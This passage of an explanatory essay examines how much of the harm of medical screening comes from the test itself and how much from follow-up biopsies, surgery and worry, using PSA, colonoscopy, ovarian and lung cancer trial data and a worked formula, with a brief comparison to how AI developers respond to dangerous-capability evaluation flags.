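# Harm from the Follow-Up to Imperfect Tests, in Medical Screening and AI Capability Testing

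## What a positive test result sets in motion

Medical screening means testing people who have no symptoms of a disease, in the hope of finding it early enough for treatment to help. Most screening tests, such as a blood sample, a swab or a scan, are simple and seldom injure anyone. But a positive result usually leads to further tests and sometimes to treatment, and these can injure people, including some who were never ill. Doctors call this chain of steps a cascade. AI companies now test their models for dangerous abilities and act on the results, which raises a similar question about whether harm comes from the tests or from the follow-up.

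Suppose a doctor measures the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) of a 62-year-old man who feels well. PSA is a protein that the prostate gland releases into the blood. Prostate cancer tends to raise the level, but so do infection and the harmless enlargement that comes with age. The man's level is high, so a urologist takes samples of his prostate with a needle (a biopsy). Two days later he is in hospital with an infection. The samples contain slow-growing cancer cells. He sleeps badly and chooses an operation to remove the prostate. The surgeon removes the whole tumour, but the operation leaves him with permanent urinary incontinence.

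The man is invented, but his injuries are well known. *Prostate Cancer Screening* (2012), by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of experts that advises on preventive care, sorts them by the step that causes them. Biopsy can cause pain, fever, bleeding, infection and temporary difficulty urinating. Treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, incontinence and bowel trouble, and carries a small risk of early death. The only direct harm to this man was a needle prick from the blood test and perhaps a bruise. His infection came from the biopsy, his sleepless nights from the diagnosis and his incontinence from the operation, so all of these count as follow-up harm. The biopsy is also a test, but its harm counts as follow-up harm because he would not have had it without the high PSA result.

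When a man has surgery for a cancer found by screening, nobody can tell him whether he needed the operation. The cancer might have killed him at 75, or he might have died of something else at 90 without ever noticing the cancer.

### The vocabulary of screening

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The PSA test falls short on both, since some men with cancer have a normal level and many men with a high level have no cancer. If the man had not had cancer, his high PSA result would have been a false positive.

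Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are true. It depends on both the test and how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that 50 men in 1,000 have prostate cancer and that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The test gives 40 true positives and 95 false ones, so its positive predictive value is about 30%. If only 10 men in 1,000 have cancer, the same test gives 8 true positives and 99 false ones, and the value drops to about 7%. In both cases most positive results are false, even though the test is fairly accurate.

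Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real condition that would never have harmed the person. If the man's tumour would never have caused symptoms, he was overdiagnosed, even though the biopsy result was correct. Brodersen (2017), in *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, notes that treating such a condition can only do harm, because it cannot improve the patient's prognosis. He adds that neither doctor nor patient can ever be sure that a particular person has been overdiagnosed. Researchers can estimate how often it happens by comparing large groups of screened and unscreened people over many years, but the man with incontinence will never learn whether he was overdiagnosed. A false positive is easier to live with in this respect, because later tests can usually clear it up.

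An incidental finding is an abnormality that doctors discover while looking for something else. If the urologist had ordered a scan of the man's prostate and the radiologist had noticed a spot on his hip bone, the spot would be an incidental finding and could start its own cascade.

### Where the idea of a cascade comes from

Writers on the subject usually cite Mold and Stein's *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (1986), a short article in the New England Journal of Medicine. A cascade is a process that, "once started, proceeds stepwise to its full, seemingly inevitable, conclusion", a definition that Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022) quote in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*. Medical Algorithms' *Cascade effect*, an entry in an online collection of clinical calculators, summarizes the risk factors that Mold and Stein identified. A cascade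 can start when a doctor works from incomplete information or does not know the patient well, when someone misreads a result, or when someone orders a test or drug that the patient did not need. It can keep going because the people involved underestimate the risk of the next intervention, feel that they have to do something, and fail to stop while stopping is still easy.

The pressure to act matters most in PSA screening. Once a man and his surgeon know about a cancer, they find it hard to leave it alone, even when that is probably the better choice.

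*Curbing Cascades of Care* (Ganguli, 2022) cites Mold and Stein and a 2002 review in which Deyo applied the idea to medical technology. Better machines can start more cascades. A scan of the head or body can show a small growth in a hormone-producing gland that would never have caused trouble, and images of the spine often show irrelevant wear. Doctors may also start cascades because they misjudge how likely a false positive is or find an ambiguous result hard to tolerate. *Screening is not always healthy* (Yong, Wong and Voo, 2022), a study of commercial health checks in Singapore, points out that paying doctors for each service can also induce them to provide care the patient does not need.

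A cascade can also begin with a routine exam, without a scan. Ganguli describes a healthy man of 30 whose doctor heard a heart murmur, probably a harmless one, at an annual visit. The doctor ordered an ultrasound of the heart, which suggested high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The man saw a cardiologist and then went into hospital, where doctors measured the pressure through a tube threaded into his heart and found that it was normal.

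Ganguli observes that in such cases each step looks like a reasonable response to the one before. At each point the choice is between a procedure with a small risk and an open question about a possibly fatal disease, and patients and clinicians tend to choose the procedure. Nobody at the start weighs the whole chain against doing nothing. The harm can also be delay. IPM Newsroom's *How a clinician's desire to be thorough can cause a harmful spiral* describes a patient whose cascade began with an unnecessary test. Six months passed between when he sought help and the second CT scan that cleared him for surgery.

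### Four kinds of harm

Harris, Sheridan and colleagues (2014), in *The Harms of Screening*, looked for a general classification of these harms, found none and proposed their own. They define harm as any negative effect that patients or those close to them perceive as a result of screening, compared with not screening, and divide harms into four domains.

| Domain | What it covers | In the PSA story |
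|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Injury and discomfort, mostly when someone does something to the patient | Infection after the biopsy, incontinence after the operation |
| Psychological harm | Anxiety, depression or distress about a particular disease, at any step | Waiting for the biopsy result, living with a cancer diagnosis |
| Financial strain | Worry and strained relationships over actual or possible costs | Bills, and fear of lost wages |
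| Opportunity cost | What people give up for lack of time, effort or attention | Weeks away from work, other health problems neglected |

Information alone can do psychological harm, but physical harm usually requires a procedure. Because the first procedure is often trivial and the later ones are not, serious injuries will tend to occur late in the chain. Harris and colleagues point out that screening helps only if the entire cascade is intact, whereas each step can do harm and the harms add up.

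Harris and colleagues illustrate the scheme with low-dose CT scans for lung cancer, which doctors offer to heavy smokers. The scans do some direct harm by exposing people to radiation, and someone screened every year from 55 to 79 could have 25 of them. Harris and colleagues call the exact size of that harm uncertain. For the harm of following up a positive scan, they used the largest trial of these scans, the National Lung Screening Trial. Over three annual rounds, 39.1% of the people scanned got at least one positive result, and 96.4% of the positive results were false. Most of the people concerned needed only more imaging, but 4.2% had an operation and 2.2% a biopsy. Serious complications were uncommon, at about 1.4%, but almost twice as many people in the screened group had a serious complication from the workup as had their lives extended by screening. Because this comparison is between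 harm and benefit, it doesn't show whether the radiation or the workup does more damage.

They also consider people whose positive result is true and whose cancer is dangerous. They estimate that screening and earlier treatment delay death for only about 20% of the people who would otherwise die of lung cancer. The other 80% die when they would have died anyway, but spend longer as cancer patients.

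The evidence is uneven across the four domains. Harris and colleagues found no studies of financial strain or opportunity cost in lung screening, and none of what it is like to live for months with a nodule that doctors are watching. Reporting on other cancers also has gaps. Axios' *Study finds gaps in reporting harms from U.S. cancer screenings* (2022) describes a review in the Annals of Internal Medicine that found inconsistent reporting of physical and psychological harms. Any tally of screening harm is therefore likely to undercount worry and lost time relative to complications, which hospitals record.

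Harris and colleagues also deliberately left out some harms because they affect people other than the patient. For example, clinics that organise screening have less time for other work, and people who constantly hear about hidden disease may come to feel less well. Brodersen uses a longer list of eight categories, including medical, societal and work-related harms.

### What the claim is, and what it is not

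The claim is that, for most screening tests, most of the harm comes from actions taken after the result. Harm here is the total across everyone tested, so a small harm to all of them from the test is compared with a larger harm to the few with positive results. The claim allows for exceptions. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel, can perforate it during the screening itself, and CT scans expose people to radiation. Worry is a little harder to classify. Anxiety before the test or while waiting for the result counts as harm from the test, while distress caused by a positive result counts as harm from the follow-up.

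Harm from follow-up does not by itself make a test useless, and PSA screening for prostate cancer is a good example. In 2012 the USPSTF judged that the benefits of PSA screening did not outweigh its harms. By 2018 it had softened this for men aged 55 to 69, and its *Final Recommendation Statement* leaves the decision to each man and his doctor. Pillay and colleagues have since reviewed 13 randomised trials with about 792,000 participants, as HealthDay's *Review Suggests Benefit for Invitations to PSA Screening* (2026) reports. For every 1,000 men invited to repeated screening from age 55 to 69, they estimate at least two fewer deaths from prostate cancer and at least six fewer cancers that spread, after 20 years. They also estimate at least 20 overdiagnosed men and at least 150 false positives. Two fewer deaths per 1,000 men is a meaningful benefit, though people can reasonably disagree about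 whether it justifies these harms.

Better follow-up can also reduce harm without any change to the test. In November 2026 the American Cancer Society, which had advised men to discuss PSA testing with their doctors, began recommending the test outright. Men at average risk should have it every two years from 50 to 69, and men at higher risk should start at 45. According to HealthDay's *New Guidelines Recommend Regular Prostate Cancer Screening For All Middle-Aged Men* (2026), the society cited stronger evidence of benefit and better handling of high readings. Under the new guidelines, a man with a high PSA repeats the test within two weeks to three months. If the second reading confirms the first, his doctor offers an MRI before they decide on a biopsy. For low-risk cancers the society supports active surveillance, which is regular monitoring with treatment only if the cancer progresses.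 With this follow-up, the man of 62 might have kept his prostate.

Some follow-up is useful. Yong and colleagues stress that a screening test improves health only through the intervention that comes after it. The same operation that left one man incontinent without benefiting him may save another man's life, and the two cases can look alike on the day of surgery. Ganguli writes that cascades lead to no important finding more often than not, but the cascades she describes often start with an unnecessary test or an unexpected result. That proportion may not hold for screening that doctors have good reason to offer. As Kim and colleagues note, a cascade can also follow a test that was well worth doing, so it does not prove that the test was a mistake.

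### The same question for AI models

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A capability flag is a finding that the model can, or that its developer cannot rule it out. The evaluation itself injures nobody as long as the model stays inside the test environment. After a flag, the developer may block certain requests, limit who can use the model or delay its release, and a government may intervene. These steps may prevent a disaster, but they may also deprive people who meant no harm of something useful. Evaluators, like doctors, can miss a real danger or report a false one, so it makes sense to ask how much of the harm from testing comes from the response to a flag and whether that response fits the finding. The comparison with medicine is weakest on who bears the harm. The man with the high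 PSA faced both the cancer and the surgery. With an AI model, the public bears much of the danger if the developer ignores a true flag, while the developer and its users bear much of the harm if it acts on a false one.

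## Calculating how much harm comes from the test and how much from the follow-up

Whether the follow-up does more harm than the test depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the test is, and how often the test and each follow-up procedure injure someone. A short formula combines these numbers. With plausible values, follow-up causes nearly all the harm when the test is a blood test, but not when it is a colonoscopy.

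### The formula

For one round of screening:

> Harm per person screened = direct harm + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × harm per false positive + prevalence × sensitivity × share overdiagnosed × harm of treatment

The direct harm of a test is averaged over everyone who takes it. *Similar perspectives on prostate cancer screening value and new guidelines* reports that when researchers asked men what harm PSA screening could do, most first answered "none", which is nearly true of the blood draw alone.

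Prevalence is the share of the people screened who have the disease. Multiplying the share who don't, 1 − prevalence, by 1 − specificity gives the share of everyone screened who get a false positive. The harm per false positive is an average over everyone who gets one, including the many who need only a second blood test or a scan.

Prevalence times sensitivity gives the share of people screened who get a true positive. Among these people, the formula counts treatment harm only for the overdiagnosed, on the assumption that the others would eventually have needed treatment even without screening.

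The cascade share is the fraction of the harm that comes from follow-up:

> Cascade share = (total harm − direct harm) ÷ total harm

All the harms have to be measured in the same unit. The simplest choice is the serious complication, such as a major bleed or a dangerous infection. This leaves out worry, cost and lost time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 50 of them (0.5%) have the disease. Of those 50, 45 test positive, but so do about 498 of the 9,950 healthy people, so only about one positive result in 12 is correct.

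Suppose 20% of the people with false positives have an invasive test, such as a biopsy, and 2% of those tests cause a serious complication. Suppose also that 30% of the true positives are overdiagnosed, and that treatment seriously injures 10% of the overdiagnosed people. The screening test itself seriously injures 1 person in 100,000.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Serious complications per 10,000 people screened |
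|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 10,000 × 0.00001 | 0.10 |
| Invasive tests after false positives | 498 × 0.20 × 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Treatment of overdiagnosed people | 45 × 0.30 × 0.10 | 1.35 |
| Total | | 3.44 |

Follow-up causes 3.34 of the 3.44 complications, so the cascade share is about 97%.

If the test itself seriously injures 3 people in 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the test causes 30 complications, the follow-up still causes 3.34, and the cascade share falls to about 10%. The two would do equal harm if the test injured about 1 person in 3,000.

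Screening for a rarer disease produces about the same number of false positives, and so about the same number of needless biopsies, but it helps far fewer people. The same would hold for AI capability flags if few of the models tested were dangerous.

Specificity matters much more, and a more sensitive test often has a lower specificity. Lin, Perdue and colleagues (2021), in *Colorectal Cancer*, reviewed the evidence on bowel cancer screening for the USPSTF. A common stool test for hidden blood has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 94% for cancer. Another version also looks for abnormal DNA, which raises sensitivity to 93% but lowers specificity to 85%. If 50 people in 10,000 have cancer, the DNA version finds nine or ten more cancers and produces about 900 more false positives. Follow-up still helps some of the people with false positives, because doctors can find and remove polyps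 (small growths on the bowel wall) that could later become cancer.

### Colonoscopy and CT scans

Besides perforating the bowel, a colonoscopy can cause heavy bleeding when the doctor removes a polyp. Lin and colleagues estimate 3.1 perforations and 14.6 major bleeds per 10,000 screening colonoscopies, or nearly 2 serious complications per 1,000.

In *The risk of bleeding and perforation from sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy*, Kindt, Martiny and colleagues (2023) estimate about 1.2 severe bleeds and perforations per 1,000 people who have a single screening colonoscopy. They rated all the evidence as very low quality, found 64 definitions of bleeding in the studies they reviewed, and consider their figures conservative. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) cites a 2008 review with a higher figure of 2.8 serious adverse events per 1,000.

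Huffstetler, Fraiman and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimate of Severe Harms Due to Screening Colonoscopy*, included only studies that tracked patients for at least 30 days. From the studies they judged most reliable, they estimate 16.4 to 36.2 severe bleeds and 7.6 to 8.5 perforations per 10,000. Most complications appeared more than 72 hours after the procedure, so a study that stops counting by then will miss them. Doctors who perform colonoscopies also tend to underestimate how often their patients are harmed. Huffstetler and colleagues contrast their results with USPSTF figures of 2 bleeds and 1 perforation per 10,000, but Lin and colleagues report much higher rates than those, so the real disagreement is smaller than the contrast suggests.

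Two randomised trials give figures in the lower half of the range. In the NordICC trial (Bretthauer, 2022), doctors in Poland, Norway and Sweden performed 11,843 screening colonoscopies. Fifteen people had major bleeding and nobody had a perforation. In a Swedish trial, Westerberg, Ludvigsson and colleagues (*Colonoscopy and fecal immunochemical testing versus usual care*, 2026) link 0.2% of screening colonoscopies to a serious adverse event. They also compared everyone invited to screening with people who were not invited, which can reveal harms that nobody traced to the procedure. Bowel, heart and circulation problems were slightly more common in the invited groups during the first year. Over the whole study, the group invited to colonoscopy had about the same rate of these problems as the uninvited group. However, only 35% of those invited had the procedure, which would dilute any effect.

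The table shows how the cascade share changes when each estimate replaces the direct harm in the worked example and the invented follow-up harm stays at 3.34 per 10,000.

| Estimate | What it counts | Serious harms per 10,000 | Cascade share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindt and colleagues | Severe bleeds and perforations | 12 | 22% |
| Bretthauer | Major bleeds (there were no perforations) | 13 | 21% |
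| Lin and colleagues | Major bleeds and perforations | 18 | 16% |
| Westerberg and colleagues | All serious events linked to the procedure | about 20 | 14% |
| ASGE | All serious events | 28 | 11% |
| Huffstetler and colleagues | Severe bleeds and perforations | 24 to 45 | 7% to 12% |

The shares are rough because real colonoscopies have their own follow-up harms, but most of the harm is direct under every estimate. A rate of 3 in 1,000 is towards the high end but plausible for ordinary practice, and the risk is higher for older patients. *Prevalence of colonoscopy-related adverse events in older adults aged over 65 years* reports 6.7 perforations per 10,000 colonoscopies in patients aged 65 to 80 and 23.8 in those over 80.

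It makes more sense to count the whole colonoscopy session as the test, including any polyp removal, because the patient agrees to it once, is often sedated, and has no chance to reconsider between the finding and the removal. A reasonable objection is that removing a polyp is treatment, which the doctor carries out within minutes of seeing a result. All 15 bleeds in the NordICC trial happened after a polyp was removed. If every major bleed counts as follow-up harm, then by the rates of Lin and colleagues about 82% of the serious complications of a screening colonoscopy come from follow-up.

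The cascade share also doesn't measure total harm. Nearly all the harm of the stool test comes from follow-up, but the test still causes less harm than giving everyone a colonoscopy. Suppose 10,000 people take the ordinary stool test and only those who test positive have a colonoscopy. With the accuracy figures above, about 634 people would need one. Colonoscopies after a positive stool test are somewhat riskier than those done as the first test, with 5.4 perforations and 17.5 serious bleeds per 10,000, according to Lin and colleagues. At those rates, the 634 would have about 1.5 serious complications. Giving all 10,000 a colonoscopy at the start would cause about 18. The gap narrows over time because people repeat the stool test every year or two and a colonoscopy only every ten years. Five rounds of stool tests would cause about 7 complications.

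CT scans cause a different kind of direct harm. In CT colonography, which examines the bowel with a scanner instead of a camera, immediate serious injury is very rare. But the scan exposes the patient to between 0.8 and 5.3 millisieverts of radiation, which Lin and colleagues say may raise the risk of cancer. The size of that risk is hard to establish because a cancer that appears decades later can't be traced to its cause. To match the follow-up harm in the worked example, radiation would have to cause a serious illness in about 1 person in 3,000. The risk from one scan may well be lower than that, but the dose adds up over years of repeated scans.

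### Repeated tests

The formula covers one round, but most people who take part in screening do so many times. At a specificity of 95%, a healthy person has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive in one round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of avoiding one in all ten rounds is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about 40% of healthy people get at least one false positive. In the worked example, ten rounds would produce nearly 5,000 false positives among about 4,000 people.

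A small difference in specificity or in the interval between tests therefore has a large effect over a lifetime. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* models people who take regular stool tests from age 50 to 74. With a test every two years at 98% specificity, about 18% of those who start out free of tumours get a false positive. The figure rises to about 30% with a test every year, and to about 40% with testing every two years at 95% specificity.

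Repeating the test has less effect on the share of harm that comes from follow-up, because ten rounds multiply both the direct harm and the false positives by ten. Overdiagnosis grows more slowly, because the first round finds cases that have built up over years and later rounds find mostly new ones.

Data on mammograms (breast X-rays) can test the arithmetic. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed nearly 3 million screenings of about 900,000 American women. With standard digital mammograms every year, 8.2% of examinations led to a recall for further tests that found no cancer. If the rounds were independent, 57.5% of women would have at least one false recall in ten years. Ho and colleagues estimate 56.3%, so the simple formula works well for the average woman.

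It works much less well for particular women. Among those aged 40 to 49 who have a newer, three-dimensional mammogram every year, the ten-year chance of a false recall is 31% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for women with extremely dense breasts. Whatever causes a false positive often persists from one year to the next. Dense tissue obscures the image each time, just as a harmlessly enlarged prostate can raise a man's PSA on every test. False positives therefore cluster, so some people get several while others get none.

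The first round also differs from later ones, partly because radiologists have no earlier images to compare it with. In *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, the false-positive rate is 4.1% at the first visit and roughly 1.4% to 2.2% at each later one. Applying the first rate to all ten visits would predict that 34% of women get a false positive, but the estimate from the actual rates is 18%. Women with a history of a breast lump had a 45% chance of a false positive, compared with 17% for women without that history. Ho and colleagues left out first mammograms, which helps explain why the assumption of independence fits their data so well.

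*Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* cites evidence that a false positive makes people less likely to attend later screening. The people who keep attending are therefore disproportionately those who have not had one.

### What the formula leaves out

In the worked example, five of the 50 people with the disease test negative. The ordinary stool test would miss 13 cancers in 50. These people may be falsely reassured by what Yong and colleagues call a "clean" bill of health, and ignore symptoms that would otherwise have sent them to a doctor. A missed cancer is not in itself a harm of screening, since without the test nobody would have found it that day either. The harm arises only if the negative result makes the person wait longer than they would have otherwise. It counts as follow-up harm because it comes from a decision made after the result, in this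 case to do nothing. More follow-up would reduce this harm but increase the harms in the formula.

The worked example also leaves out incidental findings. Lin and colleagues report that between 1.3% and 11.4% of CT colonographies show something potentially important outside the bowel that needs further tests. That is 130 to 1,140 people in every 10,000, compared with the 498 false positives in the example. It is unclear whether finding these things does more good than harm.

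The largest omission is the benefit to people with true positives. In the NordICC trial, 0.98% of those invited to a colonoscopy developed bowel cancer within ten years, against 1.20% of those not invited. For every 10,000 people invited, there were about 22 fewer cancers and about 5 major bleeds, all of which doctors stopped during a colonoscopy. *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports that deaths from bowel cancer did not fall significantly even after 13 years. Still, a test can be worth having even if most of its harm is direct.

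Some of the benefit is psychological. *The Psychological Impact of Screen‐Detected Cancer* describes the relief people feel when screening finds no cancer or finds it early.

Anxiety is the hardest harm to add to the total, because there is no natural way to measure a month of worry and a perforated bowel in the same unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year of life as less than a full year when the person is unwell. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* uses this scale to weigh the harms and benefits of Norway's breast screening programme. The scale still requires a judgment about how much to subtract for a month of worry, and many studies don't make one. According to *Predictors for psychosocial consequences of screening for liver diseases*, much of the research on whether screening is cost-effective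 counts only the money spent.

The weight given to worry can change the answer. Suppose the worry caused by each false positive in the worked example counts as a hundredth of a serious complication. The 498 false positives then add the equivalent of about 5 serious complications to the follow-up harm, more than all the biopsies and operations together. For the nearly harmless blood test, the follow-up's share of the total harm rises only from 97% to 99%. For the test that injures 3 people in 1,000, it rises from 10% to 22%, or to 64% if the worry counts as a tenth of a complication. Given the same figures for colonoscopy, a person who dreads a cancer scare and a person who dreads surgery could reasonably disagree about whether most of the harm comes from the test or the follow-up.

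## Screening trials that counted harm after a positive result

The worked example used invented figures for what happens after a positive result, but randomised trials provide real ones. They also provide a comparison that hospital records lack. Researchers randomly choose whom to invite for screening, leave the others to their usual care, and follow both groups for years. The groups start out alike apart from small chance differences, so a later gap between them is probably due to the screening.

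The comparison with an unscreened group matters because much of what follows a positive result also happens to people who never had the test. Without screening, some women still have an ovary removed because of a harmless cyst, and some men in their sixties still have heart attacks. A screening programme's records show how many operations followed positive results, but not how many of those patients would have had surgery anyway. The unscreened group provides that background rate. It also provides the best estimate of overdiagnosis, based on any excess of cancers that remains in the screened group many years after the last test.

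Screening trials randomise who is screened, but not who gets follow-up. Nearly everyone with a positive result gets some, so the trials have no comparison group that tested positive and got no follow-up. They can show how much harm screening adds in total, but researchers have to judge what caused each injury to separate the harm of the test from the harm of the follow-up. That is easy for an infected surgical wound and much harder for a heart attack months later. Trial data also include only the harms that the organisers chose to record, and most organisers set out mainly to count cancers and cancer deaths.

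### Ovarian cancer in the United States

The clearest case is the ovarian part of the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial, which Buys, Partridge and colleagues (2011) reported in *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality*. Between 1993 and 2001, ten American centres enrolled 78,216 women aged 55 to 74 and assigned 39,105 of them to screening. For six years, the centres offered these women a yearly blood test for CA-125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. For the first four years, they also offered a yearly transvaginal ultrasound.

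Among the screened women, 3,285 had a false positive. Surgeons operated on 1,080 of them, about one in three, and 163 of those 1,080 (15%) had at least one serious complication. Medical Xpress (2011) reports 222 major complications in total, so some women had more than one.

Many women had surgery because there is no easy step between a positive ovarian screen and an operation. After a suspicious mammogram, a doctor can take a small sample with a needle. *Complications from Surgeries Related to Ovarian Cancer Screening* (Baldwin, Pavlik and colleagues, 2017) explains that doctors avoid this with the ovary because a needle could rupture a malignant tumour or spread its cells. Doctors therefore usually have to remove a suspicious ovary to find out whether it contains cancer.

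Despite the operations, more women died of ovarian cancer in the screened group (118) than in the group that had usual care (100). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 18% fewer deaths with screening to 71% more. Brewer reports that after a longer follow-up there were 187 deaths in the screened group and 176 in the other. Deaths from most other causes were almost equal, at 2,924 and 2,914, which suggests that surgery did not kill large numbers of women, though a few surgical deaths would not be detectable among nearly 3,000.

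Doctors also diagnosed more ovarian cancers in the screened group, 212 against 176. This gap could also be chance, but it may include overdiagnosis. *Ovarian Cancer*, a review for the USPSTF by Henderson, Webber and Sawaya (2018), cites a later analysis of the trial, which found that screening was less likely to pick up the most aggressive tumours and suggested that overdiagnosis of slow-growing tumours could partly explain why screening saved no lives.

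The tests themselves did little damage. Henderson and colleagues report 58 minor complications, such as fainting and bruising, per 10,000 women who had the blood test, and about 3 per 10,000 who had the scan. They also report that about 48 per 10,000 screened women without cancer had a serious complication of surgery. The blood test and surgery rates are similar, but the surgical complications were much more severe. If only serious injuries count, essentially all the recorded physical harm came from the follow-up.

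### The British trial

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) was larger, with 202,638 women aged 50 to 74, and tested two screening methods separately (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016, *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*). It offered about 50,600 women a yearly CA-125 blood test, and a computer program compared each result with the woman's earlier ones. A moderately raised risk meant another blood test after three months, and a high risk meant another blood test and a scan within six weeks. It offered another group of the same size a yearly ultrasound scan, and about 101,300 women had no screening.

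Surgeons operated on 488 women in the blood-test group and 1,634 in the ultrasound group who turned out to have benign growths or normal ovaries. For each cancer that screening detected, about two women in the blood-test group and ten in the ultrasound group had such an operation.

| | PLCO, blood test and ultrasound | UKCTOCS, blood test first | UKCTOCS, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on women without cancer | 1,080 | 488 | 1,634 |
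| As a share of screened women | 3.2% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Women with a serious complication | 163 | 15 | 57 |
| As a share of those operations | 15% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Serious complications per 10,000 screened women | 48 | 3 | 11 |

Women in the American trial were about 16 times as likely to have a serious complication from an unnecessary operation as women in the British blood-test group. They were about three times as likely to have such an operation and, if they had one, about five times as likely to have a serious complication.

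Henderson and colleagues calculate that 44% of the women without cancer in the British blood-test group had at least one result that called for further tests, compared with about 10% in PLCO. Most of these British women needed only another blood test or an examination. The number of false positives is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows what doctors do about them.

In UKCTOCS, the tests' share of the harm also depends on how harm is counted. The tests caused complications in 30 women in the blood-test group and 61 in the ultrasound group, while unnecessary surgery injured 15 and 57. If all complications counted equally, the tests would have done at least half of the harm. But the test complications were minor, while Henderson and colleagues class the surgical ones as major, including blood clots, infections and damage to internal organs. Neither count includes the operation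 itself, which 2,122 women without cancer had.

Over the same years, 792 unscreened women (0.8%) had both ovaries, or their only remaining one, removed for various reasons and turned out not to have cancer. About 0.9% of the women in each screened group had the same kind of operation outside the trial. Screening evidently did not replace these operations, so the ones it prompted were additional. Jacobs and colleagues had no data on complications of the operations outside the trial, so they could not compare surgical injuries between the groups.

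Whether such harms are acceptable depends on the benefit. In the 2016 results, deaths from ovarian cancer were 15% lower in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, but the difference could have been due to chance. Jacobs and colleagues saw signs of a benefit emerging after seven years, and their preliminary estimate was one death prevented for every 641 women screened. By the figures in the table, screening 641 women would also lead to about six unnecessary operations and 0.2 serious complications, which many women would accept to prevent one death. But in the longer follow-up that Menon and colleagues published in 2021, neither screened group had significantly fewer ovarian cancer deaths than the unscreened group.

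### Why surgery went wrong more often in one trial

The 15% complication rate in PLCO is high for operations on women without cancer. The PLCO researchers sent abnormal results to the women and their doctors, who decided what to do next. In Britain, a clinician from the trial assessed women with persistent abnormalities. Henderson and colleagues note that these women went to specialist surgical centres, and suggest that this may partly explain the gap in complication rates.

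Baldwin and colleagues make a similar argument from their own university's screening programme in Kentucky, which gave more than 41,000 women yearly ultrasound scans under a fixed protocol. Of 458 women who had surgery and did not have cancer, 37 (8%) had a complication, only one of them severe. The programme counted any departure from a normal recovery within 60 days, while PLCO's 15% covers only serious complications, so the real gap may be wider than these figures suggest. But the two studies may have defined serious complications differently. The Kentucky programme also had no unscreened group, and information was incomplete for 109 of the 657 women who had surgery.

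If these researchers are right, much of the harm in PLCO could have been avoided without changing the test. Comparing the trials can't prove this, because they also differed in country, surgeons and how they defined a complication.

All three sets of figures probably leave out some later harm. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that removing healthy ovaries may affect heart health, mental health, sexual function and the risk of death. Removing them may also lower the risk of ovarian cancer, so the net effect is unclear.

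### Lung cancer

The National Lung Screening Trial compared yearly low-dose CT scans with yearly chest X-rays in about 53,000 current and former heavy smokers. Of the positive CT results, 96.4% were false. The trial's main report, *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011), lists complications separately for people with and without lung cancer. A major complication occurred after an invasive procedure in 11.2% of true positives and 0.06% of false positives.

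For every 10,000 positive scans, this means about 40 major complications among the 360 true positives and about 6 among the 9,640 false positives. Most of the serious injuries therefore happened to people with cancer, whereas the PLCO and UKCTOCS figures above are for women without it. Many of the people with lung cancer had surgery that may have saved them, since the CT group had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths. Under the formula in the previous section, injuries to people with cancer count as harm from screening only if those people were overdiagnosed. That is a simplification, because screening led to an extra operation, and perhaps extra years of life, for people whose cancer would otherwise have been found too late for surgery.

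The reason for the low rate among false positives is that most of these people only had more scans. Once doctors moved on to an invasive procedure, complications were fairly common. Rendle and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Rates of Downstream Procedures and Complications Associated With Lung Cancer Screening in Routine Clinical Practice*, a study of 9,266 people screened in American health systems. About 16% had an abnormal first scan, and roughly nine in ten of these did not have lung cancer. Among people who had an invasive procedure after an abnormal scan, the complication rates were much higher than in the trial:

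| | National Lung Screening Trial | Routine practice |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 17.7% | 30.6% |
| Major complication | 9.4% | 20.6% |

The gap probably has several causes. People who volunteer for trials tend to be healthier than ordinary patients, and a lung biopsy is more dangerous for someone with other illnesses. The trial also took place largely at major medical centres with experienced specialists. Part of the gap may come from how complications were counted. Rendle and colleagues identified them from procedure codes in medical records, while the trial's staff reviewed participants' records. A code can show, for example, that a patient had a chest drain, but not whether the biopsy made it necessary.

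It is unclear how much of the gap is real, but the figures agree in direction with those from the ovarian trials. Harm from follow-up varies with the patient and the hospital, so a trial's complication rate may underestimate the rate at clinics that later adopt the test.

### Prostate cancer

Infections like the one that put the man in the opening example in hospital are uncommon, but screening trials recorded them. In the prostate part of the PLCO trial, about one in eight of the screened men had a biopsy after a positive result. Pinsky, Parnes and Andriole (2014), in *Mortality and complications after prostate biopsy*, found about 20 complications per 1,000 biopsies, including about 8 infections. Men who had a biopsy were no more likely to die in the next four months than comparable men who did not.

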